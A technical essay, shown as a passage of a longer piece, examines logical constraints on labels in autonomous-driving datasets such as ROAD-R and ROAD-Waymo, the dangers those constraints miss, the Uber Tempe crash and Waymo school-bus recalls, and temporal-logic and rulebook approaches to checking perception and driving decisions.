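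Likewise, in ROAD-R, identifying five of the six motor vehicles and two of the three colours would rule out all the swaps counted above, because the last vehicle and the last colour follow by elimination. Seven labelled boxes could supply this information if the network already grouped all cars together, all buses together and so on. Real networks don't group them so neatly, which is one reason detectors need many more labels.

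To use the method, someone has to write out the rules and state the correct matching. In the worst case, checking for shortcuts is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and finding the smallest repair from a list of possible facts is NP-hard. The main analysis also assumes that each output matches exactly one label. This excludes a network that calls both red lights and pedestrians "red light", the kind of error that the collapse score for BDD-OIA measures. If the user drops this assumption, the solver can search for these cases too.

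A fact in the list of rules doesn't by itself make the network recognise a red light. The network still has to learn that from labelled images, so the two remedies could work together. The solver would identify which concepts need labelled examples, and prototypes would help the network learn from only a few.

For detectors trained on ROAD-R's annotations, shortcuts are mainly a risk when training also uses unlabelled video. On BDD-OIA, concept F1 fell for an ordinary DeepProbLog network as the share of unlabelled images grew, but stayed fairly steady for the version with prototypes.

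### Requirements that are false on the road

ROAD-R forbids labelling a traffic light both Red and Amber. But according to the Highway Code's *Light signals controlling traffic*, red and amber together also mean stop, and drivers must not start until green shows. The government's guidance *Traffic signals*, updated in 2023, gives the same rule for England, Scotland and Wales. A detector that correctly reports both lamps therefore violates this requirement.

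Repairing this correct prediction makes it false. If the repair deletes Amber, the remaining Red label still means stop, but the warning that green is next is lost. Deleting Red is worse, because amber on its own comes before red, and a driver may continue through it if the car is so close to the line that stopping might cause an accident. A car approaching the junction could apply that exception to a light that is still red.

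A network whose output layer enforces this requirement can never report red and amber together. Semantic loss only biases training, as Bortolotti and colleagues point out, so a network trained with it could still learn to report both lamps from enough annotations that include both.

The simple correction is to delete the ban on Red with Amber and keep the bans on Green with either. This would add one colour combination for each of the two kinds of traffic light. With 221 possible sets of locations, that makes 442 more admissible predictions, out of nearly five million.

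The rule that a cyclist cannot be labelled Brake is nearly always true under the dataset's definition, which requires lit brake lights. There are exceptions because the Cyclist label includes riders of electric bicycles, some of which have brake lights. But anyone who reads "not Brake" as "not slowing down" will be wrong whenever a cyclist brakes.

Other requirements also have exceptions. One rules out pedestrians overtaking, but a jogger who runs around a slow walker fits the definition of Overtake, moving around a slow-moving road user. Another allows only pedestrians to push objects, but a van can push a broken-down car. Such events are rare, but a self-driving car still needs to recognise them.

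### Why the annotations didn't expose them

Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every annotated box satisfied, but those boxes come from one group of annotators and one city.

The ban on Red with Amber probably survived because the annotators gave each light a single colour. British signals show red and amber together for about two seconds, or some 24 frames at the videos' frame rate, and the camera very likely filmed this many times in nearly three hours of driving around Oxford. If the annotators did label only one colour per light, the requirement describes their habit, and checking it against their labels could not have shown that it was false.

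Some requirements passed because nothing in the data could violate them. A clause such as "an emergency vehicle cannot push an object" is true of every box that has no emergency vehicle. ROAD-Waymo reports that the Oxford annotations contain no emergency vehicles, although another passage in the paper implies that there were a few. Sixteen of the 243 clauses begin with "not Emergency vehicle" or an equivalent. If the data had no such vehicles, all 16 would have passed whatever else they required.

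Even for common road users, the test is weaker than the count of 560,000 boxes suggests, because the boxes belong to only 7,029 tubes and successive boxes in a tube are nearly identical. Suppose an exception affects one road user in 10,000. If the tubes were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that none contained the exception, in which case the false requirement would pass the test.

A larger dataset would be more likely to include the exception. With ROAD-Waymo's 54,000 tubes, the chance of missing it would be about 0.5%. But ROAD-Waymo's annotators had to resolve every violation, which could lead them to change a correct label to satisfy a false requirement. The finished annotations would then agree with the requirement. To guard against this, someone would have to review both the requirement and the label whenever they conflict.

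### From Oxford to American cities

ROAD-Waymo kept 196 of ROAD-R's requirements, removed 47 and added 55, for a total of 251. Most of the changes follow from differences between the two datasets' labels. ROAD-Waymo has one traffic light label instead of two, which alone makes 30 of the old requirements unusable. Of the 55 additions, 25 keep two new labels, Left parking and Right parking, separate from each other and from other locations. Others deal with reversing, changing lanes, bus lanes and a new agent, Small vehicle.

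The added requirements forbid labelling a box as both Small vehicle and any of six other agents. They don't forbid combining Small vehicle with Pedestrian, Bus or Emergency vehicle, so a box can still be labelled as both a pedestrian and a small vehicle.

None of the 55 additions reflects the change from driving on the left to driving on the right. This matters for at least one ROAD-R requirement, which bans Outgoing lane with Right pavement but allows Outgoing lane with Left pavement. The requirement suits Britain, where the outgoing lane runs beside the left pavement and someone stepping off the kerb may be in both places. In America, the outgoing lane runs beside the right pavement, so applying the requirement unchanged would reject a correct description of someone stepping off the kerb.

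The ban on Red with Amber, by contrast, is more accurate in America, where lights normally go straight from red to green. The labels can't describe some American signals, though. A school bus flashes red lights to make other drivers stop, but ROAD-R's Red label applies only to traffic lights, and its requirements forbid using that label for a bus.

The best way to train with requirements may also differ between datasets. In the Oxford test of six detectors, the Łukasiewicz penalty helped more on average than the Gödel penalty. On ROAD-Waymo's test videos, the Gödel penalty raised a SlowFast detector's f-mAP for locations from 13.07 to 14.07, and the Łukasiewicz penalty lowered it to 12.69.

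The detectors themselves transfer badly. The table gives f-mAP for I3D detectors trained and tested on videos from the two countries.

| Trained on | Tested on | Agents | Actions | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Oxford | 24.12 | 15.92 | 10.51 |
| Oxford | America | 5.25 | 3.50 | 2.47 |
| America | America | 15.42 | 13.00 | 12.90 |
| America | Oxford | 11.76 | 3.94 | 3.98 |
| Both | Oxford | 26.00 | 15.82 | 8.90 |
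| Both | America | 16.62 | 13.39 | 12.57 |

For agents, accuracy falls by more than a factor of three from Oxford to America but not in the other direction. The paper reports this difference without limiting it to agents, but the American detector's f-mAP for actions and locations also fell by more than a factor of three in Oxford. Training on both countries improved the results for agents in both places but lowered those for locations, slightly in America and by 1.6 points in Oxford. One possible reason is that oncoming traffic is on the right of the camera car in Britain and on the left in America, so the same position in the image can need opposite labels.

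The requirements would not reveal such a mix-up. If a detector from Oxford labels an oncoming American car as Car, Move towards and Outgoing lane, the labels describe a car driving on the wrong side of the road, but the requirements allow them because no clause links an action to a lane. An output layer could make all of this detector's labels in America consistent even if most of them were wrong, and the detector would then have no violations in either country.

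## Dangers that per-box requirements cannot express

The labels on a box can all be correct and still leave out what makes a scene dangerous. Each ROAD-R requirement is a formula over the labels of one box in one frame, so it cannot refer to earlier frames, other boxes or anything the detector has no label for.

### Six kinds of missing information

Every label set in this table satisfies all 243 requirements.

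| What is missing | Labels | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| An undetected road user | Bus, Stop, Bus stop | A child stepping out in front of the bus has no box |
| Change over time | Cyclist, Move away, Outgoing lane | The cyclist has drifted a metre towards the car's lane in the last second |
| Distance and speed | Pedestrian, Crossing, AV lane | The pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph |
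| Relations between boxes | AV traffic light, Green; in a second box, AV traffic light, Red | The boxes show the same signal repeated on both sides of the road, so one colour is wrong |
| An object outside the vocabulary | Other traffic light | The box contains a fallen tree |
| A lawful exception | AV traffic light, Red; in a second box, Pedestrian, Stop, Junction | The pedestrian is a police officer waving traffic through the red light, and the car is blocking an ambulance |

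The requirements apply only to boxes that the detector returns. If it returns none, it violates no requirement, however many people are on the road.

The danger from a pedestrian in the lane depends on numbers that the labels don't contain, such as the car's speed. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, that is about 29 metres from 45 mph but only 13 metres from 30 mph, not counting any delay before the brakes act. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the slower car can stop in time and the faster car can't, even though the labels are the same in both cases.

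Contradictions between boxes also go unnoticed. ROAD-R bans labelling one box both Red and Green, but it allows one box to be Red and another Green when both show the same signal. Similarly, a detector can draw two overlapping boxes around one person and label one Pedestrian and the other Cyclist. Banning such pairs would require a way to tell that both boxes show the same signal or the same person.

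The requirements allow no correct description of a fallen tree, because every box must have one of the ten agent labels. A box around the tree violates them if it has no agent label, but not if it is labelled a traffic light. Other hazards, such as flooded lanes and construction zones, have no natural box. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its software in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars could detect the water but didn't respond strongly enough. Another NHTSA notice concerns Waymo cars that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. The planned remedy includes enabling the software to detect construction zones. ROAD-R has no label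 for either hazard.

The police officer is a harder case because the requirements can forbid a correct detection. ROAD-R's definition of Indicating left includes hand signals, but Giunchiglia and colleagues ban that label for pedestrians. A detector that correctly reported an officer pointing left would violate the ban, and a constrained output would have to remove the signal or label the officer as something other than a pedestrian. It is more dangerous when an officer holds traffic back at a green light, because a car that relies on the labels will drive into the junction.

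### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published what the car's software had recorded. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. The woman was walking from left to right, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

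The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and started again.

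The last column of the table gives the closest ROAD-R agent label.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | ROAD-R agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Car |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Car or none |
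| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Cyclist |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Cyclist |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path | Cyclist |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path | Cyclist |

No entry has two agents at once, so the sequence violates none of ROAD-R's 45 bans on pairs of agents. With a suitable action and location, such as Move away and Outgoing lane, the Car and Cyclist boxes would satisfy every other requirement too. An "other" box with only a location label would violate one requirement, that every box have an agent. Enforcing that requirement would not have helped, because a repair that weighted all changes equally would have reported a traffic light in the road.

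The correct labels were Pedestrian, Push object, Crossing and Outgoing lane, with AV lane replacing Outgoing lane as she reached the car's lane. The requirements allow these labels throughout, so they would not have stopped a better detector from labelling her correctly.

The software most needed her earlier positions. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB report, she walked roughly 30 feet across the road in those 5.6 seconds, or about five feet per second towards the car's lane. Two positions a second apart would have shown where she was going, however the software classified her. Instead, it repeatedly went back to treating her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane.

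One ROAD-R requirement might have exposed Uber's misclassification of the pedestrian. It requires anything that pushes an object to be a pedestrian, so a detector that recognised the pushing would have violated it by also labelling her a cyclist. In the NTSB's account, Uber's software had no label for pushing. If the software had corrected her class 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would still have been nearly 160 feet away, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet by braking within the software's own limits. But the correction would have been another change of class, so the software would again have discarded her earlier positions.

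A detector that relied only on video, as the ROAD-R detectors do, would have had even less time. The woman becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera about two seconds before impact, 3.6 seconds after radar detected her. Before she became visible, such a detector would have had no box to check against the requirements.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted that the woman would be in the car's path, but it didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, which was no longer possible. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down for most of the last six seconds. The car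 hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency even if that can only reduce the force of a crash. None of these changes involved a rule about which labels can occur together. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during testing, might also have prevented the collision. In Volvo's own simulations, it did so in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors.

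### What Tempe implies for the missing crossing rule

Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it did not account for their plans to cross there. It could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. NTSB attributes the software's failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian partly to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it describes the crosswalk assumption as part of path prediction, not recognition.

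Giunchiglia and colleagues left out a similar assumption, that pedestrians should cross at crossings. As a clause, it would be

¬Pedestrian ∨ ¬Crossing ∨ Crossing location.

The correct labels for the woman in Tempe violate this clause. A repair could satisfy it by either deleting Crossing or adding Crossing location. With the first change, the planning software would receive the information that a person was in the lane, but not that she was crossing it. With the second, the labels would show a crosswalk that did not exist.

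The crash therefore supports the decision to leave the rule out, but the evidence is imperfect because the software's assumption about pedestrians was not the only problem. The software also never classified the woman as a pedestrian. With a stable classification, it might have predicted her path despite that assumption.

The woman's crossing violated Arizona statutes, and signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But the reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they occasionally met people crossing between junctions. Giunchiglia and colleagues checked their draft requirements against data, and checking the assumption against recordings of Uber's drives would probably have shown that it was false.

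Crosswalks are useful evidence of where people are likely to cross. Uber's revised software treats crossing elsewhere as one of several possible goals for a pedestrian, which uses that evidence better than a clause with no exceptions would.

### School buses: stopping, then driving on

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. In ROAD-R, a bus showing these signals in the opposite lane has the same labels as one waiting in a queue. The Stop label also implies that the bus is ready to move, which is wrong for a bus that is loading children.

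NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's later request for information, the car came from a side street on the right of a stopped school bus, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the other side of the bus, so the car may not have had a clear view of it at first. Nothing published so far establishes what the car's software had recognised.

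In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had stopped, or were stopping, for school buses with active signals and then set off again too early. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

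If this account is right, the cars perceived the buses well enough to stop for them, and the fault was in how they predicted the bus's intentions and chose what to do. No requirement on the bus's labels could have caught this fault, even with added labels for a school bus and an extended stop arm, because all the labels could have been correct. A formula would also have to include the car's own action, as the brake-or-accelerate formula tested by Manginas and colleagues does. The car would violate the rule "if a stop arm is out, stay stopped" in the first frame in which it drove on. But this is a rule about conduct, and it would need further conditions to exclude buses on roads the car isn't using.

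Waymo changed the software so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. It installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases in a letter that NHTSA has published. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The installation took until 17 November, so these five cases alone don't show that the update failed.

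### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A different kind of mistake occurred on 12 January 2026, after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

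This is the one part of the school bus cases that a label requirement might have caught. Suppose the software had separate labels for an extended stop arm and for active signals, and a requirement that the first implies the second:

¬Stop arm out ∨ Active signals.

If the detector had recognised the arm, the worker's answer would have violated this requirement, and the software could have kept the car waiting while it asked again. But the software had to ask, so it may not have recognised the arm with any confidence. Without the Stop arm out label, the requirement is satisfied and the software accepts the wrong answer. A rule about conduct, such as "If the signals are active, stay stopped", would have been no better protection if it relied on the same answer, because it permits driving on once the software has recorded that the signals aren't active.

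ROAD-R could not have produced the contradiction because it has no label for a stop arm or a bus's stop signals. The description of the bus would therefore have been admissible whichever answer the worker gave.

If the worker's mistake was one of perception, others made it too. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three of them in the lane beside it before the question was answered. Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in one school year by drivers, mostly human, who passed its buses, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The raw counts can't show whether they are safer, because far more human drivers than Waymo cars pass Austin's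 school buses.

### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the January case. According to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the agency later began investigating another case, from 25 March 2026, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had stopped for students.

In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query that replaced its first investigation. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But citations are an incomplete measure, since the first incident Waymo traced to the original fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then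 drove on, didn't lead to one.

NHTSA's query is meant to determine whether the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones or involved missed signals, wrong answers from remote workers or something else. It is not a finding that the update failed. Until the causes are known, it is impossible to say how many of the later incidents better perception would have prevented.

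## Requirements over time, distance and traffic law

Requirements can constrain changes between frames, the gap between two vehicles or the car's own actions, as well as the labels of one box. These broader requirements catch faults that ROAD-R's clauses miss, but they also rely on more of the software's estimates, such as other vehicles' speeds.

### Objects that flicker

The simplest check across frames is a short program, which *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls a model assertion. It takes a detector's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score for any suspected error, or zero if it finds none.

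A car in a video should not vanish and come back a moment later. The user sets a time limit T, and the program flags any object that appears or disappears more than once within T seconds. If T is one second and the detector loses a parked car for a tenth of a second, the program flags the car because it disappears and reappears within the limit. A car that drives into view and stays there appears only once, so the program doesn't flag it.

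Kang and colleagues picked 50 random cases that each assertion had flagged and checked by hand whether the detector had really made a mistake.

| Assertion | What it flags | Real detector errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object that vanishes and returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object that shows up only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | A box from the laser sensor (lidar) with no matching camera box | 98% |

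For the first two assertions, the other flags came from mistakes in matching boxes between frames. The figures are approximate because each is based on only 50 cases, and the true value for Appear could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. They also don't measure what share of all errors the assertions catch. Checking for flicker, for example, won't reveal an object that the detector misses in every frame.

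The flagged frames can also improve the detector. When a car vanishes for one frame, the program can average its boxes from the frames before and after, and use the result as a training label. Kang and colleagues trained a detector on 1,000 frames from a video of a street at night, 750 of which the flicker assertion had flagged. Its mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. The constrained loss on ROAD-R gained less than one point on average, probably because the ROAD-R detectors had already trained on plenty of labelled video from Oxford, whereas Kang and colleagues' detector had learned from still photographs and had never trained on that street.

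On nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, accuracy rose from 10.6 to 14.1, but that gain came from copying lidar boxes into the camera images. The flicker assertion was not useful there because the data had only two frames per second.

An assertion can also check that an object keeps the same class over time, and replace any class that differs with the most common one. This makes the labels consistent, but the most common class may be wrong. Uber's software in the Tempe crash never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so choosing its most common classification could not have produced the right answer. Sometimes an object's class really does change, as when a cyclist gets off and starts pushing the bicycle.

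### Logics for tracked objects

Temporal logic can express such checks as formulas instead of programs. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" (□), which means "in this frame and every later one". Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adapts temporal logic to object detectors. A TQTL formula can pick out an object, store the time and compare the object's class and score in later frames. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) gives the example that an object classified as a cyclist with a score above 0.7 must still be classified as a cyclist, with a score above 0.6, in each of the next five frames.

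Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, provide real data on which to try this. They ran a detector on six frames from KITTI, a collection of German driving videos. The frames span a fifth of a second, and the object numbered 2 received these labels:

| Time (seconds) | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 |
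| 0.04 | Cyclist | 0.57 |
| 0.08 | Pedestrian | 0.65 |
| 0.12 | Cyclist | 0.59 |
| 0.16 | Pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | Cyclist | 0.62 |

The formula already fails in the second frame, where the score drops to 0.57. Each of these labels would satisfy ROAD-R if the box also had a suitable action and location.

In three of the six frames, the detector also drew a pedestrian box entirely inside the cyclist's box, probably around the same person. TQTL cannot forbid this because it cannot describe how boxes overlap. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which treats boxes as regions and can refer to their overlap, their area and the distance between them.

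### The vanishing pedestrian

Suppose we want to require that a tracked pedestrian does not vanish within a second unless they leave the view or something hides them. In the style of STPL, with three abbreviations, this is

□ ∀p@x □ (τ − x ≤ 1 → Box(p) ∨ Left(p) ∨ Hidden(p)).

The part ∀p@x takes each pedestrian p in a frame and stores that frame's time as x. The formula then checks the later frames, where τ is the current time. For one second, each frame must contain a box for p, unless p's most recent box was near the edge of the image (Left) or overlapped another object's box (Hidden).

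An example trace has five frames, each 1,000 pixels wide, and "near the edge" means within 50 pixels of it. A parked van occupies pixels 600 to 800 in every frame. The table gives the left and right sides of two pedestrians' boxes, which are level with the van.

| Frame | Time (seconds) | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300–340 | 500–540 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 310–350 | 535–575 |
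| 3 | 0.4 | 320–360 | 570–610 |
| 4 | 0.6 | No box | No box |
| 5 | 0.8 | 340–380 | No box |

Pedestrians A and B both disappear in frame 4. B's last box overlapped the van by 10 pixels, so B counts as hidden. A's last box was far from the edge of the frame and overlapped nothing, so neither occlusion nor leaving the frame explains A's disappearance, and the formula is false for this trace.

The exception for B is broad because overlapping boxes don't show which object is in front. The formula would also hold if the detector lost someone standing in full view between the camera and the van. Lidar distance measurements could help tell the two cases apart.

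The formula also works only if each person keeps the same number. In the KITTI frames, a pedestrian on the right is number 4 in the first frame and number 3 in the second, so the formula would wrongly flag number 4 as having vanished. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching boxes by class and overlap where the numbers aren't reliable.

A check of KITTI's human annotations against a similar requirement found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sets of images. The annotations record whether something largely blocks the view of an object. In one set of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds to find three frames with a wrong label.

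A monitor checking such a formula in a moving car can report a violation as soon as A vanishes, but it takes a full second to confirm that A has not vanished, and a car travelling at 45 mph covers 20 metres in that time. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule that checks the previous frame instead. If an object away from the edges of the image scores above 0.8, it must have scored above 0.7 in the frame before. This gives an immediate answer, but it raises a false alarm when a child steps out from behind a van and the detector recognises the child at once.

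Balakrishnan and colleagues' monitor took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects in a driving simulator. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula compares at once, because ten objects form 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, counting repeats. They did not measure how many detector errors the monitor caught.

### Safe distance and the cut-in exception

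Traffic law restricts what the car does, so a formula for it needs the car's own position and speed. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has written parts of German traffic law in temporal logic. One rule, which Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use, concerns the distance to the vehicle ahead. In simplified form, it is

□ (Same lane ∧ In front ∧ ¬Recent cut-in → gap ≥ d).

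The safe distance d must let the following car stop without a collision if the leading car suddenly brakes. Suppose the follower travels at speed v and the leader at speed u, both can brake at a rate a, and the follower takes a time δ to react. The follower needs vδ + v²/2a to stop and the leader needs u²/2a, so

d = vδ + v²/2a − u²/2a.

If a car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) follows another at 25 (56 mph), both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the follower's reaction time is half a second, the safe distance is 15 + 56.25 − 39.06, or about 32 metres. If both cars travelled at 30 metres per second, it would be 15 metres.

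The formula compares where the two cars stop. If the follower can brake harder than the leader, the cars could collide before they stop, so a complete definition needs further cases. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes that Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover to verify their definition of safe distance.

Suppose the slower car changes lane and ends up 20 metres in front of the follower. The gap is 12 metres too short through no fault of the follower, so the exception gives it a few seconds to restore the distance. If the follower brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the gap is long enough after about 1.4 seconds. The gap has shrunk to 16 metres by then, but the follower is almost as slow as the leader and needs less room. If the follower doesn't brake, the gap falls to 5 metres after three seconds. With a three-second allowance, the monitor would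 report no violation until then, so a car can comply with this rule while in serious danger.

Somebody has to choose the length of that allowance, and a court may disagree. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list nine earlier formal versions of traffic rules, covering matters such as overtaking and junctions. Only two took account of court decisions and lawyers' feedback.

### Checking a driving decision before the car acts

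Lin and colleagues use formal rules to check decisions by a language model. The model receives a written description of the scene and ranks several actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. The software translates each action into temporal logic and adds the traffic rules. It then calculates the reachable set, which contains every position and speed the car could reach in the next few seconds while obeying the resulting formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users.

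Suppose that after the cut-in, the language model ranks "keep speed, stay in lane" first and "slow down, stay in lane" second. Keeping speed leaves a gap of 5 metres when the allowance runs out, but the rule requires 32 metres. No state satisfies the formula at that point, so the reachable set is empty and the software rejects the action. It then checks slowing down, which passes. If every action failed, the car would follow a fail-safe path.

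An empty set proves that the action cannot comply. If the set is not empty, the planning software may still fail to find a suitable path, because the calculation slightly overestimates what the car can reach. Lin and colleagues tested the method on single decisions and in simulations where each decision affected what happened next. They report that it can provide provably safe actions even in dense traffic, and lawful ones where possible. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the predicted positions of all obstacles, which the proof takes as given.

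### Rulebooks

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of it, and the car can either brake in its lane or swerve across a solid white line into an empty lane. A rulebook is a ranked list of rules for such cases, each with a measure of how badly a plan breaks it. To choose between two plans, the car finds the highest-ranked rule on which they differ and prefers the plan that breaks it less.

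| Rule, highest first | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Don't hit a person | Impact at 4 metres per second | No impact |
| Don't hit an object | No impact | No impact |
| Don't cross a solid line | 0 seconds across | 2 seconds across |
| Don't brake hard | 8 metres per second squared | 3 metres per second squared |

The plans already differ on the first rule, so the car swerves. If both plans avoided the cyclist, the car would choose between them by the third rule and brake in its lane.

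Ranking the rules differs from the MaxSAT repair of labels, which adds up the penalties for all the changes. A ranking prevents any number of minor offences from outweighing a collision, as they could in a sum. But it also lets a tiny improvement on a high rule justify any breach of the lower ones. If the first rule measured the probability of hitting someone, the car would cross any number of solid lines to cut that probability by one in a billion, or would never set off. The top rules therefore need an acceptable level of risk, which is a decision for the public and its regulators as much as for engineers.

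A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, for instance if nobody has decided whether blocking an ambulance is worse than mounting an empty pavement. Some pairs of plans then can't be ranked by the rulebook, and the software needs another way to choose between them. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites work on "least-violating" control, which looks for the plan that breaks the rules as little as possible.

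### Language models as translators of traffic law

Writing traffic law as formulas is slow, and each country needs its own set. TR2MTL, a 2024 system cited in the same survey, uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always".

There is little evidence about how reliable such translations are. The closest recent test used engineering requirements, not law. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lebioda and colleagues in which language models turned written requirements into code for a driving simulator. The code could work, but people still had to correct errors and omissions. Language models have improved quickly since then and may now do better.

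An omission in a traffic rule can be hard to notice. Suppose a language model translates the safe-distance rule as

□ (Same lane ∧ In front ∧ ¬Cut-in → gap ≥ d),

where "Cut-in" is true only while the other car is changing lane. The formula contains the exception and has no syntax errors. But the exception ends as soon as the lane change does, so the follower immediately violates the rule and gets no time to fall back. Running the formula on recordings of careful human drivers would expose this mistake, because it would accuse many of them. The opposite mistake, an exception that never ends, would accuse nobody. Finding it requires a recording of a driver who stays too close long after a cut-in. Checking the translated version of ROAD-R against annotations has the same limit.

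Ferrag and colleagues describe another approach, which uses no formulas. The system looks up the traffic laws relevant to the current scene and uses a language model to check whether each possible action is legal. This handles vague wording better than formulas do, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the law correctly or give the same answer each time. Driving also requires more than knowledge of the law. In another 2025 study that Ferrag and colleagues cite, GPT-4 did well on driving theory questions, but no model passed the video-based hazard perception test.

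### When the perceived scene is wrong

All of these monitors rely on the software's perception of the scene. The safe-distance rule applies to every vehicle the software has detected in front. If the software misses a cyclist, the rule has nothing to apply to and is automatically satisfied, so the monitor reports that the car is complying with the law even if it hits the cyclist.

Other perception errors cause wrong verdicts too. In these examples, the car travels at 30 metres per second, with the same brakes and reaction time as before.

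| On the road | In the software | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist is 10 metres ahead | Nothing is ahead | Complies |
| A car is 40 metres ahead at 20 metres per second | The car is travelling at 25 metres per second | Complies |
| A car 20 metres ahead at 25 metres per second has been in the lane for a minute | The car moved into the lane a second ago | Excused |
| The lane is empty | A stationary car is 10 metres ahead | Violation |

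In the second row, the true safe distance is 46 metres, but the software calculates 32. In the third, an error in the car's estimated position makes the car seem to have cut in, which triggers the exception.

Independent evidence can reduce this dependence, which better logic can't remove. Kang and colleagues' Agree assertion compares lidar with the camera, so it can reveal a road user that only the lidar has detected, but not one that both sensors have missed. Conditions such as heavy rain can impair both.

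Requirements can also compare consecutive frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe a nuScenes scene in which a car is visible in the camera image but has no lidar points or box until the next frame. The scene violates their formula, which requires that a car close ahead also appear in the previous frame. The monitor can therefore flag the miss only after the detector has found the car.

The dependence matters less in testing than on the road. In a simulator, the software under test may miss a cyclist, but a monitor can still use the cyclist's true position to report correctly that the car came too close. Carefully annotated recordings also provide true positions, apart from errors in the annotations.

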